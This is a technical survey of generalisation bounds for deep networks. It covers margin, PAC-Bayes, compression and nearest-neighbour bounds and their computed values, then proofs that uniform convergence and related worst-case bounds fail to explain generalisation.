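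A network that strongly amplifies small changes still has small all-layer margins, but $a(x)$ depends on the amplification at each training example. Because $a(x)$ is hard to compute exactly, Wei and Ma bound it from below for smooth networks. The main quantity for each layer is then the length of the layer's input times the sensitivity of the output to that layer, divided by the ordinary margin. In the six-layer example with alternating doubling and halving, the length times the sensitivity is at most 2 for every layer, whereas the product of the other five spectral norms is 32. The generalisation bound still contains the weight norms of each layer, and a second term that controls how quickly the sensitivity changes near each example. For ReLU networks, Wei and Ma state a bound in terms of the all-layer margin itself.

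They also trained networks to enlarge the all-layer margin by finding a harmful disturbance for each example and then updating the weights on the disturbed network. On CIFAR-10, a 28-layer residual network's error on held-out images fell from 3.82% to 3.00%, and from 8.17% to 6.01% when 20% of the training labels were random. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 18.85% to 17.78%. Each figure is the best from a single run. Dropout, which also disturbs the hidden layers, did not give the same improvement. The experiment supports the all-layer margin as a training target but does not test the size of the bound.

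Lyu, Wang and Zhou (2018), in *Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Margin Distribution*, also measure the network on the training data, and replace the minimum margin with the mean and standard deviation of the margins. Let $\lambda$ be the standard deviation divided by the mean. Their bound is proportional to $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, which does not change when the weights are rescaled. In place of spectral norms, it uses terms that compare the length of each layer's output on the training examples with the maximum length that the layer's norm allows. The bound favours margins that are all close to their mean, so its training-error term also counts examples with unusually large margins.

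They turned this into a loss function that penalises margins below or above a band. On CIFAR-10 without regularisation, AlexNet's test accuracy was 72.2% with cross-entropy loss and 76.8% with the new loss. The mean margin also rose from 2.38 to 3.20 standard deviations, which reduces the factor $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ from 2.4 to 1.9. With both dropout and batch normalisation, accuracy rose less, from 85.8% to 87.6%.

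Their theorem is less secure than these results. The proof applies measurements from the training inputs to fresh inputs by treating both as independent draws from one distribution. That would be correct if the weights were fixed before anyone drew the sample, but training chooses the weights to suit the training inputs. Lyu and colleagues say the bound can be non-vacuous, but they rescale the curve they plot beside the measured error to fit the error's range.

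## What the bounds come to when computed on trained networks

Papers that prove margin bounds for neural networks seldom give the value of the bound for a trained network. Bartlett and colleagues plotted trends without the constants, and Lyu and colleagues rescaled their curve to fit beside the measured error. When researchers have calculated the value, it has usually been far above 100%. The bounds below 100% use other methods, and most apply to a modified version of the trained network.

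### Two margin bounds in numbers

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It classified all of them correctly and had an error of 7.55% on held-out images. They computed the main expression in several earlier bounds, ignoring depth factors and logarithms. The smallest value, about $10^{15}$, came from a simplified form of the 2017 spectral bound. Dividing this value by the number of training examples and taking the square root gives a bound on the error rate of about 140,000, or 14 million percent, which is nearly two million times the measured error. The expression contains the square of the product of the layers' spectral norms, so an average norm of 2.5 across the 19 layers is enough to bring it to about $10^{15}$.

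Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, evaluated a margin bound that uses the *path norm*, which is the sum over all paths from an input to the output of the product of the absolute weights along each path. Their network had one hidden layer of 600 units and was trained to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. The complexity term is about 0.093 times the path norm divided by the margin, so the bound exceeds 100% unless the margin is at least about one eleventh of the path norm. A standard random initialisation already has a path norm of about 390, which would require a margin of 36.

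Dziugaite and Roy favoured the bound by starting from weights 400 times smaller than usual and by choosing the best margin after seeing the data, without adding the small term that the theorem requires for this choice. The bound still exceeded 100% within the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below the 50% expected from guessing. Margins grew during training, but the path norm grew faster. Penalising the path norm kept the bound below 100% only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stayed at 20% to 30%, and the bound was then no better than guessing. Under ordinary training, a network of the same size had a test error of 1.8%.

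### Bounds that grow with the training set

The spectral bounds can also get worse as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST training sets of different sizes $m$. They updated the weights after every example and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. At every sample size, the margin $\theta$ in the bound is therefore 10 and the share $L_\theta$ of examples below it is at most 1%, so only the weights and the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ can change the bound.

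The test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$, where $m$ is the training set size, while the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. The ratio of bound to error therefore increased about 13-fold or more with every tenfold increase in data.

The bounds grow with $m$ because the weight norms do. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $m$, and the distance between the trained and initial weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$. Both bounds multiply this product by each layer's distance from its initial weights, relative to that layer's spectral norm, and divide by $\theta\sqrt{m}$. If the five layers share the product's growth equally, each spectral norm grows as $m^{0.2}$, and a distance that grows as $m^{0.4}$ gives a relative distance that also grows as $m^{0.2}$. The bounds then grow as $m^{1 + 0.2 - 0.5} = m^{0.7}$,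 close to the measured rate.

Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to rescue the bounds:

- They set $\theta$ to the median margin, which gives up on half of the training examples, since $L_\theta$ is then 50%. The median margin grew only as $m^{0.2}$, and the bounds still grew as $m^{0.48}$.
- They looked for a better reference point than the initial weights. Two networks that started from the same weights and trained on independent samples ended up far apart, and the distance between them grew with $m$ about as fast as the distance from the start, so no single reference point is close to both.
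- They changed the width to 128 and 2,000 units, and the bounds grew as $m^{0.94}$ and $m^{0.79}$.
- They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units. Here the bounds were almost constant, falling as $m^{-0.066}$ at best, and the test error fell as $m^{-0.35}$.

In the second experiment, every network on the straight line between the two sets of trained weights also had the same test error as the two trained networks. The distance that makes the bounds grow therefore had no visible effect on accuracy.

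Larger batches make the bounds scale better with the number of training examples, $m$. With 32 examples per update, the bounds fell as $m^{-0.23}$ and the test error as $m^{-0.44}$, so ten times the data cut the bounds by 41% and the error by 64%. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the noise in single-example updates drives the weights further from their starting point. But when they increased the batch size with the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, the bounds fell by about two orders of magnitude while the test error rose slightly. They concluded from these results that uniform convergence itself might be at fault, and went on to prove that it fails in some examples.

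### Randomised networks

The first bounds below 100% for networks with more weights than training examples came from the PAC-Bayes method. Write $P$ for the prior and $Q$ for the distribution from which the randomised classifier draws a new network for every prediction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat e(Q)\,\|\,e(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(m/\delta)}{m-1},$$

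where $\hat e(Q)$ and $e(Q)$ are the average training and test errors. The left side is the relative entropy between two error rates, as in the equilibrium-margin bound. On the right, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the relative entropy between the two distributions, which measures how much information training has added to the prior. A weight that can vary widely without harming accuracy adds little.

Dziugaite and Roy measured directly how much noise a network's weights can tolerate, whereas the spectral bound of Neyshabur and colleagues relies on a worst-case calculation of that tolerance. They trained a network as usual, then placed a normal distribution around its weights with a separate variance for each one. Gradient descent adjusted the weights and variances to minimise the bound itself. They centred the prior on the random initial weights because swapping two hidden units leaves a network's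 function unchanged, and centring it on zero would add a penalty to the bound for choosing among the many equivalent copies.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, trained network | Test error, randomised network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
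| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |

For the first network, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ was 5,144, which is about 7,400 bits, or 0.13 bits per training image. Storing the same weights at 32 bits each would take 15 million bits. On random labels, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ rose to 201,131 and the error bound rose to 135%, so the bound correctly gave no guarantee.

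The bounds are about five to six times the error of the randomised network, which makes them far tighter than the margin bounds. They apply only to that network, and randomising the weights roughly doubled the error of the network that ordinary training produced. They also change in the wrong direction with depth. With 600 units per layer, adding a second and third hidden layer raised the bound from 16.1% to 20.1%, though the trained network's test error fell slightly.

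María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later trained networks to minimise PAC-Bayes bounds from the start. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) lists their error bounds as 21.7% on ten-class MNIST and 90.0% on CIFAR-10. The bounds fell to 1.5% and 16.7% with a prior built by training a network on part of the data. The bound is then computed on the rest of the data, and only the change from the prior counts as complexity.

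### Compressed networks

Arora and colleagues started from the finite-set bound. If $q$ numbers describe a network and each can take $r$ values, there are $r^q$ such networks, and the gap between training and test error is at most of order $\sqrt{q\ln r/m}$. A trained network usually has too many weights for this bound to help. But if a much smaller network gives nearly the same scores on every training example, the bound can be applied to the smaller network. The margin determines how much the scores may differ, since a difference smaller than the margin changes few or no decisions.

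Their method compresses a weight matrix by recording its inner products with a small set of random matrices, whose entries are +1 or −1 and do not depend on the data. An average of the random matrices, weighted by these inner products, approximates the original matrix. The error behaves like random noise, and in VGG-19 such noise faded quickly as it passed through the later layers. The spectral bound assumes that each layer amplifies the error as much as it can, so using the measured effect instead removes much of the bound's slack.

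The resulting bound is still above 100%. Arora and colleagues list effective parameter counts for seven of VGG-19's layers that add up to 4.2 million, though the layers have 6.9 million weights. The later layers compress to 1–3% of their size, but two early layers have more effective parameters than weights. With 50,000 training images, these seven layers alone put the bound above 600% at any margin, even ignoring constants and logarithms. That is about two orders of magnitude above the measured error, compared with six for the spectral bound. The guarantee also covers only the compressed network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended it to the original network and used the same framework to give simple proofs of the strongest known bounds for support vector machines and boosting.

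Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed networks with ordinary engineering tools and computed a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior gives lower probability to networks with larger files. The bound on test error was 46% on MNIST, where such networks have an error of about 1%, and 96.5% on ImageNet. They called their bounds far from tight, but noted that better compression could tighten them. If an ImageNet network with 10% training error and 30% test error fit into 30 KB, the PAC-Bayes formula would give a bound of about 32%.

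Lotfi and colleagues compress further by restricting training itself. They write the weights as

$$w = w_0 + Pv,$$

where $w_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix (not the prior), and $v$ is a vector with far fewer entries than the network has weights. Training changes only $v$. Next they round the entries of $v$ to a handful of values, which they also learn, and encode the result so that common values take fewer bits. The code must also list the values and their frequencies.

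Suppose $v$ has 3,500 entries, each of which takes one of seven values and needs 2 bits on average. The whole code is about 7,200 bits, or 0.9 KB. With 50,000 training images, the bound is about 10% if the compressed network makes no training errors, and about 62% if it mislabels 40% of the images.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained the following bounds with 95% confidence. The last column uses priors trained on part of the data.

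| Data | Best earlier bound, fixed prior | Lotfi and colleagues, fixed prior | Lotfi and colleagues, trained prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 46.5% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The 16.6% on CIFAR-10 that Wilson cites appears in the last column. Lotfi and colleagues warn against reading much into such figures. When their method automatically set how much to change the pretrained prior, the change was almost zero, and the bound became essentially a test on held-out images. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the pretrained network gave guarantees at least as good as earlier bounds with trained priors. Such a bound certifies the error but does not explain why the training that produced the prior worked.

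The bounds with fixed priors do reflect some known facts about generalisation. With shuffled labels, they were 100% at every length of $v$. A convolutional network had a lower bound than a fully connected one with the same number of weights, but lost this advantage when Lotfi and colleagues scrambled the images' pixels. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. However, Lotfi and colleagues list as a limitation that the bounds favour small networks, whereas larger ones tend to have lower test error.

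### The objection to compression bounds

In *Position*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis dispute that these bounds explain generalisation. They recomputed the bounds for CIFAR-10 and MNIST at different sample sizes, separating the compressed network's training error from the complexity term. The training error was large, and it rose with the sample size towards the compressed network's test error. A standard network makes almost no training errors, so they argue that the bound is close to the test error mainly because the compressed network already does badly on the training set.

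The published ImageNet figures support this objection. The compressed network took up 46.3 KB and had an error bound of about 94%. With 1.28 million training images, the PAC-Bayes formula gives a bound that high only if the compressed network mislabels nearly three-quarters of them. The objection is weaker on MNIST, where a size of 0.38 KB and a bound of 11.6% imply a training error of about 4%, so the complexity term accounts for most of the bound.

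Zhang and Louis also found that $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ barely changed with the number of training examples on either data set. A measure of what the network has learned should arguably grow with more data. But this test is weak because they fixed the number of entries in $v$ (3,500 in one CIFAR-10 experiment and 10,000 in another), which mostly determines the length of the code. The method of Lotfi and colleagues chooses the number that gives the lowest bound, and could choose a larger one for a larger sample.

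### Random functions that fit the data

Valle-Pérez and Louis avoid both weight norms and compression. Their bound depends on the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a network with random weights labels the whole training set correctly. It follows from the PAC-Bayes method if $P$ is the distribution of functions that random weights produce, and $Q$ is the same distribution restricted to functions that fit the training set. The training error is then zero, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is exactly $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the marginal likelihood. For large $m$ the bound is roughly

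$$\text{test error} \le 1 - e^{-\ln(1/p)/m}.$$

If the labels are simple enough for random networks to produce them relatively often, $p$ is larger and the bound is smaller. Because $p$ is far too small to estimate by sampling networks, the calculation approximates the scores of a very wide random network with a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process.

*Position* gives values for 10,000 MNIST images in two classes. For a fully connected network, the bound was 14.2% and the test error was between 3.1% and 3.4%. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the bound was 10.1% and the test error was between 1.4% and 2.5%. A bound of 14.2% corresponds to about 0.22 bits per image, whereas memorising random two-class labels takes one bit per image. When Zhang and Louis scrambled the pixels of every image separately, which left almost nothing to learn, the test error rose to about 49% and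 the bound to 53%.

Valle-Pérez and Louis also compared 19 architectures on five image data sets, in more than 1,000 experiments, and found that the bound followed the test error across data sets, architectures and sample sizes. They proved that, for large samples, the bound is optimal up to a constant if the test error falls as a power of the sample size, as it usually does in practice. Unlike the spectral bounds, it therefore falls as the training set grows.

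The bound leaves out the training process, so it has the same value whichever optimiser trains the network, and it cannot reflect the features that a finite-width network learns. It applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, so it holds for the deployed network only to the extent that training behaves like such a draw.

### The tightest bounds of 2026

*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for the network as trained, without adding noise or compressing it. The paper uses the network's *representation* of an image, the list of numbers that the last hidden layer passes to the output layer. A *nearest-neighbour classifier* labels a new image by a majority vote among the training images whose representations are closest to its own.

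They split the training set into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one part. For each extra network they measure three rates:

1. how often the nearest-neighbour classifier mislabels the omitted images,
2. how often it disagrees with the extra network on those images,
3. how often the extra network disagrees with the network trained on all the data, on new unlabelled images.

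If the full network mislabels an image, at least one of these three events must happen, so the sum of their rates, plus allowances for chance, is an upper bound on its test error. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the allowances added nearly four percentage points.

| Network | Data | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
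| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 31.9% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 44.6% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.3% |

The previous best comparable bound for an unmodified network on CIFAR-10 was 17.4%, from *Bound to Disagree*, for a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.8%. The new bound is 13.0%, for a ResNet-18 with a test error of 4.7%. The method is simpler for networks pretrained on other images, because the representation does not depend on the new data. A nearest-neighbour classifier built on the representation of one such network, DINOv2, had a bound of 23.1% on ImageNet and an error of 20.9%.

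Göring and colleagues also suggest why bounds on randomised networks are looser. They added random noise to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. At one noise level, the network's accuracy fell to 67%, but the nearest-neighbour classifier was still right on 84% of the images. The output layer is more sensitive to noise than the representation, and this sensitivity loosens a bound that randomises all the weights.

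Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the new bound is a refined form of testing on held-out data. It has no term for margins or weight norms, and it is weaker than an ordinary test. For the ResNet-50 above, Hoeffding's inequality with the 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 test images bounds the error at 5.7%. The new bound uses the same images without their labels, requires five more training runs, and gives 12.4%. Its advantage is that the three rates can be read separately. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100 they were 43.7%, 20.2% and 35.4%, so the representation separated the classes poorly and removing a fifth of the data changed more than a third of the predictions.

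## Proofs of what worst-case bounds cannot show

The spectral bounds grow with the training set, which led Nagarajan and Kolter to suspect that the problem lay in uniform convergence itself, the method behind most margin bounds. Any one bound might be large only because the set of classifiers was too big, so they constructed a learning problem in which no choice of set gives a small bound.

### A linear classifier that learns signal and noise

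Each input in their problem has two parts. The signal $x_1$ has a few coordinates and equals $2yu$, where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ training examples. The noise $x_2$ is independent of the label. Its $D$ coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $32/D$, so its squared length is close to 32.

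Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step that raises the sum of the margins $y(w \cdot x)$. The resulting weights are

$$w_1 = 2mu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,x_2^{(i)}.$$

The signal weights $w_1$ point in exactly the right direction. The noise weights $w_2$ are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

Suppose $D = 1{,}000m$. The signal adds 4 to the margin of every example, but the contribution of the noise depends on the example:

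- On a fresh input, the noise is almost perpendicular to $w_2$ and adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The margin is 4 ± 1, and the test error is about 0.004%.
- On a training input, the noise vector is itself one of the terms in $w_2$, so it adds its own squared length, 32. The margin is about 36.
- If we reverse the sign of a training input's noise and keep its signal and label, the noise subtracts 32. The margin is about −28.

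So the classifier gets nearly every new input right but misclassifies every training input once its noise is reversed. Because the noise distribution is symmetric about zero, the reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original.

The usual bound for linear classifiers is already useless here. The weight vector has length $\sqrt{4m + 32m} = 6\sqrt{m}$, the inputs have length about 5.66, and the margin is 36. The product of these lengths, divided by the margin and by $\sqrt{m}$, is 0.94 for any number of examples, because the length of the weight vector is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. Bartlett and Mendelson's constant of 4 raises this to 3.8. A sharper theorem of the same type would not help, since Larsen and Schalburg's bound for halfspaces, which is optimal up to a constant, has a main term of 0.99 before its constant.

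### Why a smaller set of classifiers does not help

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels suggested counting only the classifiers that training produces from realistic data. Nagarajan and Kolter take this idea to its limit. They consider any collection of training sets with total probability at least $1-\delta$, and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from those sets. The tightest possible uniform convergence bound is then the largest difference between the test error of any of these classifiers and its error on any training set in the collection.

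Their Theorem 3.1 shows that this bound is at least $1-\epsilon$ if $\delta$ is at most 1/4 and $D$ is large enough, although the algorithm's generalisation gap is at most $\epsilon$. To prove it, draw a training set $S$ at random and list what could go wrong:

1. $S$ is outside the collection, which has probability at most $\delta$.
2. The noise-reversed version of $S$ is outside the collection. This also has probability at most $\delta$, because the reversed set has the same distribution.
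3. The classifier learned from $S$ has a test error above $\epsilon$, again with probability at most $\delta$.
4. The classifier gets some point of the reversed set right, with probability at most $2\delta/3$.

These probabilities add up to less than $4\delta$, so at least one $S$ avoids all four problems. The collection then contains both $S$ and its reversed version. The classifier learned from $S$ has a test error of at most $\epsilon$ but misclassifies every point in the reversed set, so the two errors differ by at least $1-\epsilon$, which is 99.99% in the example.

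For any fixed classifier, the chance of drawing its reversed training set is negligible. But each classifier has a different reversed set, and uniform convergence can discard only one collection of training sets, with total probability $\delta$, for all classifiers together. The bound is therefore close to 100% even if every classifier in the set has a tiny test error.

The theorem's constants are conservative. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, they require $D$ to be at least about 13,500 times $m$, though the direct calculation above shows the same effect when $D$ is 1,000 times $m$. Nagarajan and Kolter also prove a version for an infinitely wide network with exponential units, where the number of noise dimensions need only grow as the logarithm of $m$.

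Bounds that give each classifier its own value, as margin bounds do, fail for the same reason. PAC-Bayes bounds that researchers have converted into statements about a single trained network also fail, because they are never smaller than the two-sided bound in the theorem. Setting $w_2$ to zero would leave a classifier with very few weights, no test errors and a small bound, but in this example no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier.

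The Rademacher argument also bounds the difference between the average training and test margins, divided by $\theta$. In this problem the averages are 36 and 4 and $\theta = 36$, so this alone makes the bound at least 0.89. Nagarajan and Kolter use *pseudo-overfitting* for the underlying behaviour, in which the scores are much larger near the training inputs but the decision boundary stays simple. They found only a little of it in their five-layer networks on handwritten digits, where the difference between average training and test margins fell as $m^{-0.33}$ and was well below the margin threshold of 10 for large training sets. Pseudo-overfitting therefore does not explain why the spectral bounds grew on those networks.

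### The same effect in a trained network

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether ordinary training can produce such classifiers. They used two classes of points in 1,000 dimensions, one spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training points $m$ grew from 4,096 to 65,536, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$.

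They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. Because the points are spread evenly, the moved set has the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every moved point, even with about 60,000 of them. Its decision boundary runs between the spheres almost everywhere, but bulges around each training point far enough to enclose the nearest point of the other class. The rest of the proof is the same as before.

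The result depends on the settings. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2, the network classified both the test points and the moved points perfectly, so the argument no longer applied. The result also requires the network or the input dimension to be large compared with the training set. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale and irregular on a small one. The sphere experiment makes this plausible, but the test needs a transformation that leaves the data distribution exactly unchanged, and photographs have no obvious one.

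### One-sided bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter note that their result leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. They also note that it covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far test error can lie above or below training error.

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, explain why the second limit matters. In the linear example, a good classifier performs badly on an unlucky sample, but to guarantee good performance we only need to show that bad classifiers are unlikely to do well on the training set. This one-sided statement is trivially true for the classifiers that training produces in the example, because none of them has a large test error. But restricting the bound to those classifiers requires already knowing what the bound is supposed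 to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques are two-sided and not easy to make purely one-sided.

*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows that one-sided bounds also fail under the slightly stronger requirement that they hold for a class of problems rather than a single one. The class includes every direction the signal might have, because the designer of a bound does not usually know the direction in advance.

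In the linear example, suppose the signal may point along $u$ or $-u$, and the training set $S$ comes from the problem with $u$. Training on the same labels and noise in the problem with $-u$ would have produced a classifier with signal weights $-2mu$ and the same noise weights as before. On $S$, this classifier's margins are −4 + 32 = 28, so it makes no training errors. On fresh inputs from the problem with $u$, its margins are −4 ± 1, so it gets nearly all of them wrong. Any set of classifiers that contains the usual ones for both directions therefore contains, for nearly every training set, one with zero training error and nearly 100% test error.

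### Classifiers close to the maximum margin

The misleading classifier has weights of the same length as the good one, and its training margins are 28 instead of 36, or 78% as large. The good classifier has the largest minimum margin that any classifier of its length can reach in this problem. Any other classifier with a minimum margin near that maximum must point in nearly the same direction, which limits how much of the signal it can lose. The table gives the largest possible test error at each margin when $D = 1{,}000m$.

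| Minimum margin, as a share of the maximum | Largest possible test error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 85% | 99% |

Glasgow and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the dimension is at least a constant times the number of examples, every classifier close to the maximum margin has almost no test error, while one with half the maximum margin may fail completely. They prove the same for a two-layer network that learns a rule no linear classifier can represent. In both problems, classifiers close to the maximum margin generalise over a range of signal strengths where uniform convergence provably fails.

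Classical margin bounds cannot reproduce such a sharp change because they shrink only as an inverse power of the margin. A bound proportional to $1/\theta$ that is valid for the classifier at 85% of the maximum margin must be at least 0.99 there. It is therefore at least 0.84 for the maximum-margin classifier, whose test error is 0.004%. A bound proportional to $1/\theta^2$ would still be at least 0.7.

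Glasgow and colleagues' guarantee applies only to classifiers very near the maximum margin. Gradient descent approaches that margin so slowly that a classifier may have separated the training data long before the guarantee applies to it.

### Uniform convergence for a nearby classifier

The most direct defence of uniform convergence is to apply it to a different classifier. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the learned classifier $h$ with a *surrogate* $Q$, which makes more training errors but depends less on the details of the training set. The generalisation gap of $h$ is, on average, the sum of three terms:

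$$[\text{test}(h) - \text{test}(Q)] + [\text{test}(Q) - \text{train}(Q)] + [\text{train}(Q) - \text{train}(h)].$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term, and other arguments handle the rest.

One of their examples imitates the construction of Nagarajan and Kolter. The inputs are strings of, say, 100 random bits, and the label depends on whether ones or zeros are in the majority. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings that are not in the training set but would match a training string if all their bits were flipped. With 1,000 training examples, its test error is at most $1{,}000/2^{100}$. But flipping every bit in the training set gives another, equally probable set, and the classifier almost certainly misclassifies every string in it.

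The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of each training string and fills them in at random for each prediction. Its test error is on average the same as the original classifier's, and it is wrong on the flipped training set about once in $2^k$ cases. Uniform convergence then holds for the surrogates. Discarding 20 bits bounds the original classifier's generalisation gap at 1.4%, and discarding 30 bits bounds it at 0.0013%.

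Their other example is linear regression with more features than examples, where the learned function fits noisy labels exactly. The surrogate is the function that the same algorithm would have learned from labels without noise. This works only if one knows the noise-free labels or the distribution of the bits. Negrea and colleagues can explain why an algorithm generalises on a problem whose distribution is known, but their method does not compute a numerical bound from a training set and its margins, as a margin bound does.

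Another approach works with the learned function itself. According to Glasgow and colleagues, work from 2020 and 2021 by Zhou, Koehler and others bounds the test loss in linear regression for all short weight vectors that fit the data perfectly. These bounds are one-sided because they do not cover functions that fit badly. Yang and colleagues showed in 2021 that the bounds are still loose for the shortest vector that fits perfectly.

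### Bounds computed from the learned function alone

Nagarajan and Kolter's example has no label noise and concerns one method of proof, while Bartlett and Long study noisy regression and allow any method of proof. This is the same Peter Bartlett who proved the 1996 theorem.

The *least-norm interpolant* is the shortest weight vector that fits all the training labels exactly. Its *excess risk* is its expected squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. Suppose a bound on excess risk is valid for a broad class of distributions, depends only on the learned function, the number of examples $m$ and the confidence level, and does not get much worse when $m$ grows by up to a factor of two. Then there are distributions on which the true excess risk falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ while the bound, for most sample sizes, stays above a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

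The proof compares two problems. In one, every example takes its input from a fixed list of $2m$ points drawn from a Gaussian distribution, with fresh label noise each time. After about $1.39m$ examples, half of the list has appeared, and about 35% has appeared exactly once. At an input that has appeared once, the interpolant reproduces the single noisy label, so its expected squared error on a new example with that input is twice the noise variance. The best predictor's error equals the noise variance, so the interpolant's excess risk is at least about 35% of the noise variance.

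In the other problem, inputs come from the Gaussian distribution itself and never repeat, and Bartlett and Long adjust the label noise to match. The interpolant depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each one, so the learned function has the same distribution in both problems. Here, though, the memorised noise is spread over so many dimensions that it adds little error on new inputs. A bound large enough to be valid for the list is far too large for the Gaussian distribution.

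A bound that also used the training inputs could distinguish the problems, because the training sets from the list contain repeats. Bartlett and Long's theorem therefore does not literally cover margin bounds, which use the training examples as well as the weights.

### Bounds that may use the whole training set

Gastpar and colleagues remove that restriction. The simple form of their argument uses one algorithm designed to exploit the bound, and their main theorem shows that the failure is widespread. Suppose there are $d$ equally probable points that the classifiers can label in every possible way, the true labelling is chosen at random, and the training set has $m \le d/2$ examples. One algorithm ignores the data and always returns the true labelling, so its test error is zero. Another returns a random classifier among those that fit the training set. It is wrong on about half of the points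 it has not seen, so its test error is at least about $(d-m)/(2d)$.

The training set and the returned classifier have the same joint distribution in both cases. Any formula that depends only on them therefore gives the same distribution of values, and for at least one of the algorithms it is often wrong by at least half the difference between the test errors, which is $(d-m)/(4d)$. Here $m$ is the number of points the training set covers and $d$ is the number the classifiers can label freely. If $m = d/2$, the test errors are 0 and 25%, and this minimum error is 12.5 percentage points. It approaches 25 points when $m$ is much smaller than $d$, as in large networks.

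Theorems of this kind complement Nagarajan and Kolter's. Gastpar and colleagues cover every bound computed from the training set and the classifier, however it is proved, but require it to be tight for all the labellings at once. Nagarajan and Kolter consider only uniform convergence, and show that it fails on a single fixed distribution that the prover knows completely.

Knowing the learning algorithm does not always let us tell whether a learned rule generalises. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with rules that multiply each of $d$ input numbers by a hidden weight, add the results and take the remainder after division by 11. Any two different rules disagree on 10/11 of inputs, so the learned rule is either always right or wrong on about 91% of inputs. Suppose the algorithm prefers a family of rules with $m$ free weights and returns one that fits all $m$ examples if it can. For at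 least about 90% of samples, some rule in the family fits, whether or not the family contains the true rule. A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that the family contains the true rule, and so that the learned rule is right.

Any method of estimating this algorithm's test error, even one that uses full knowledge of how the algorithm works, is off by at least 45 percentage points with probability above 40% for some true rules. Guessing 0 or 91% by coin toss would be right half the time. An algorithm that learns its preferred rules well therefore cannot have a guarantee that is tight for every rule in the larger set. Neural networks can represent the two-label version of these rules, and some special architectures can learn a suitable subset of them, so this trade-off applies to at least some networks.

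Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that how much their theorem matters for published bounds is open to dispute. They argue that it covers the spectral and path-norm bounds, but accept that others may disagree or may not care whether a bound is tight everywhere. The theorem also relies on arbitrary labellings, unlike the labels of real photographs. They therefore recommend that researchers proposing a bound for large networks state the data distributions on which it is meant to be tight, or what it assumes about the learning algorithm.

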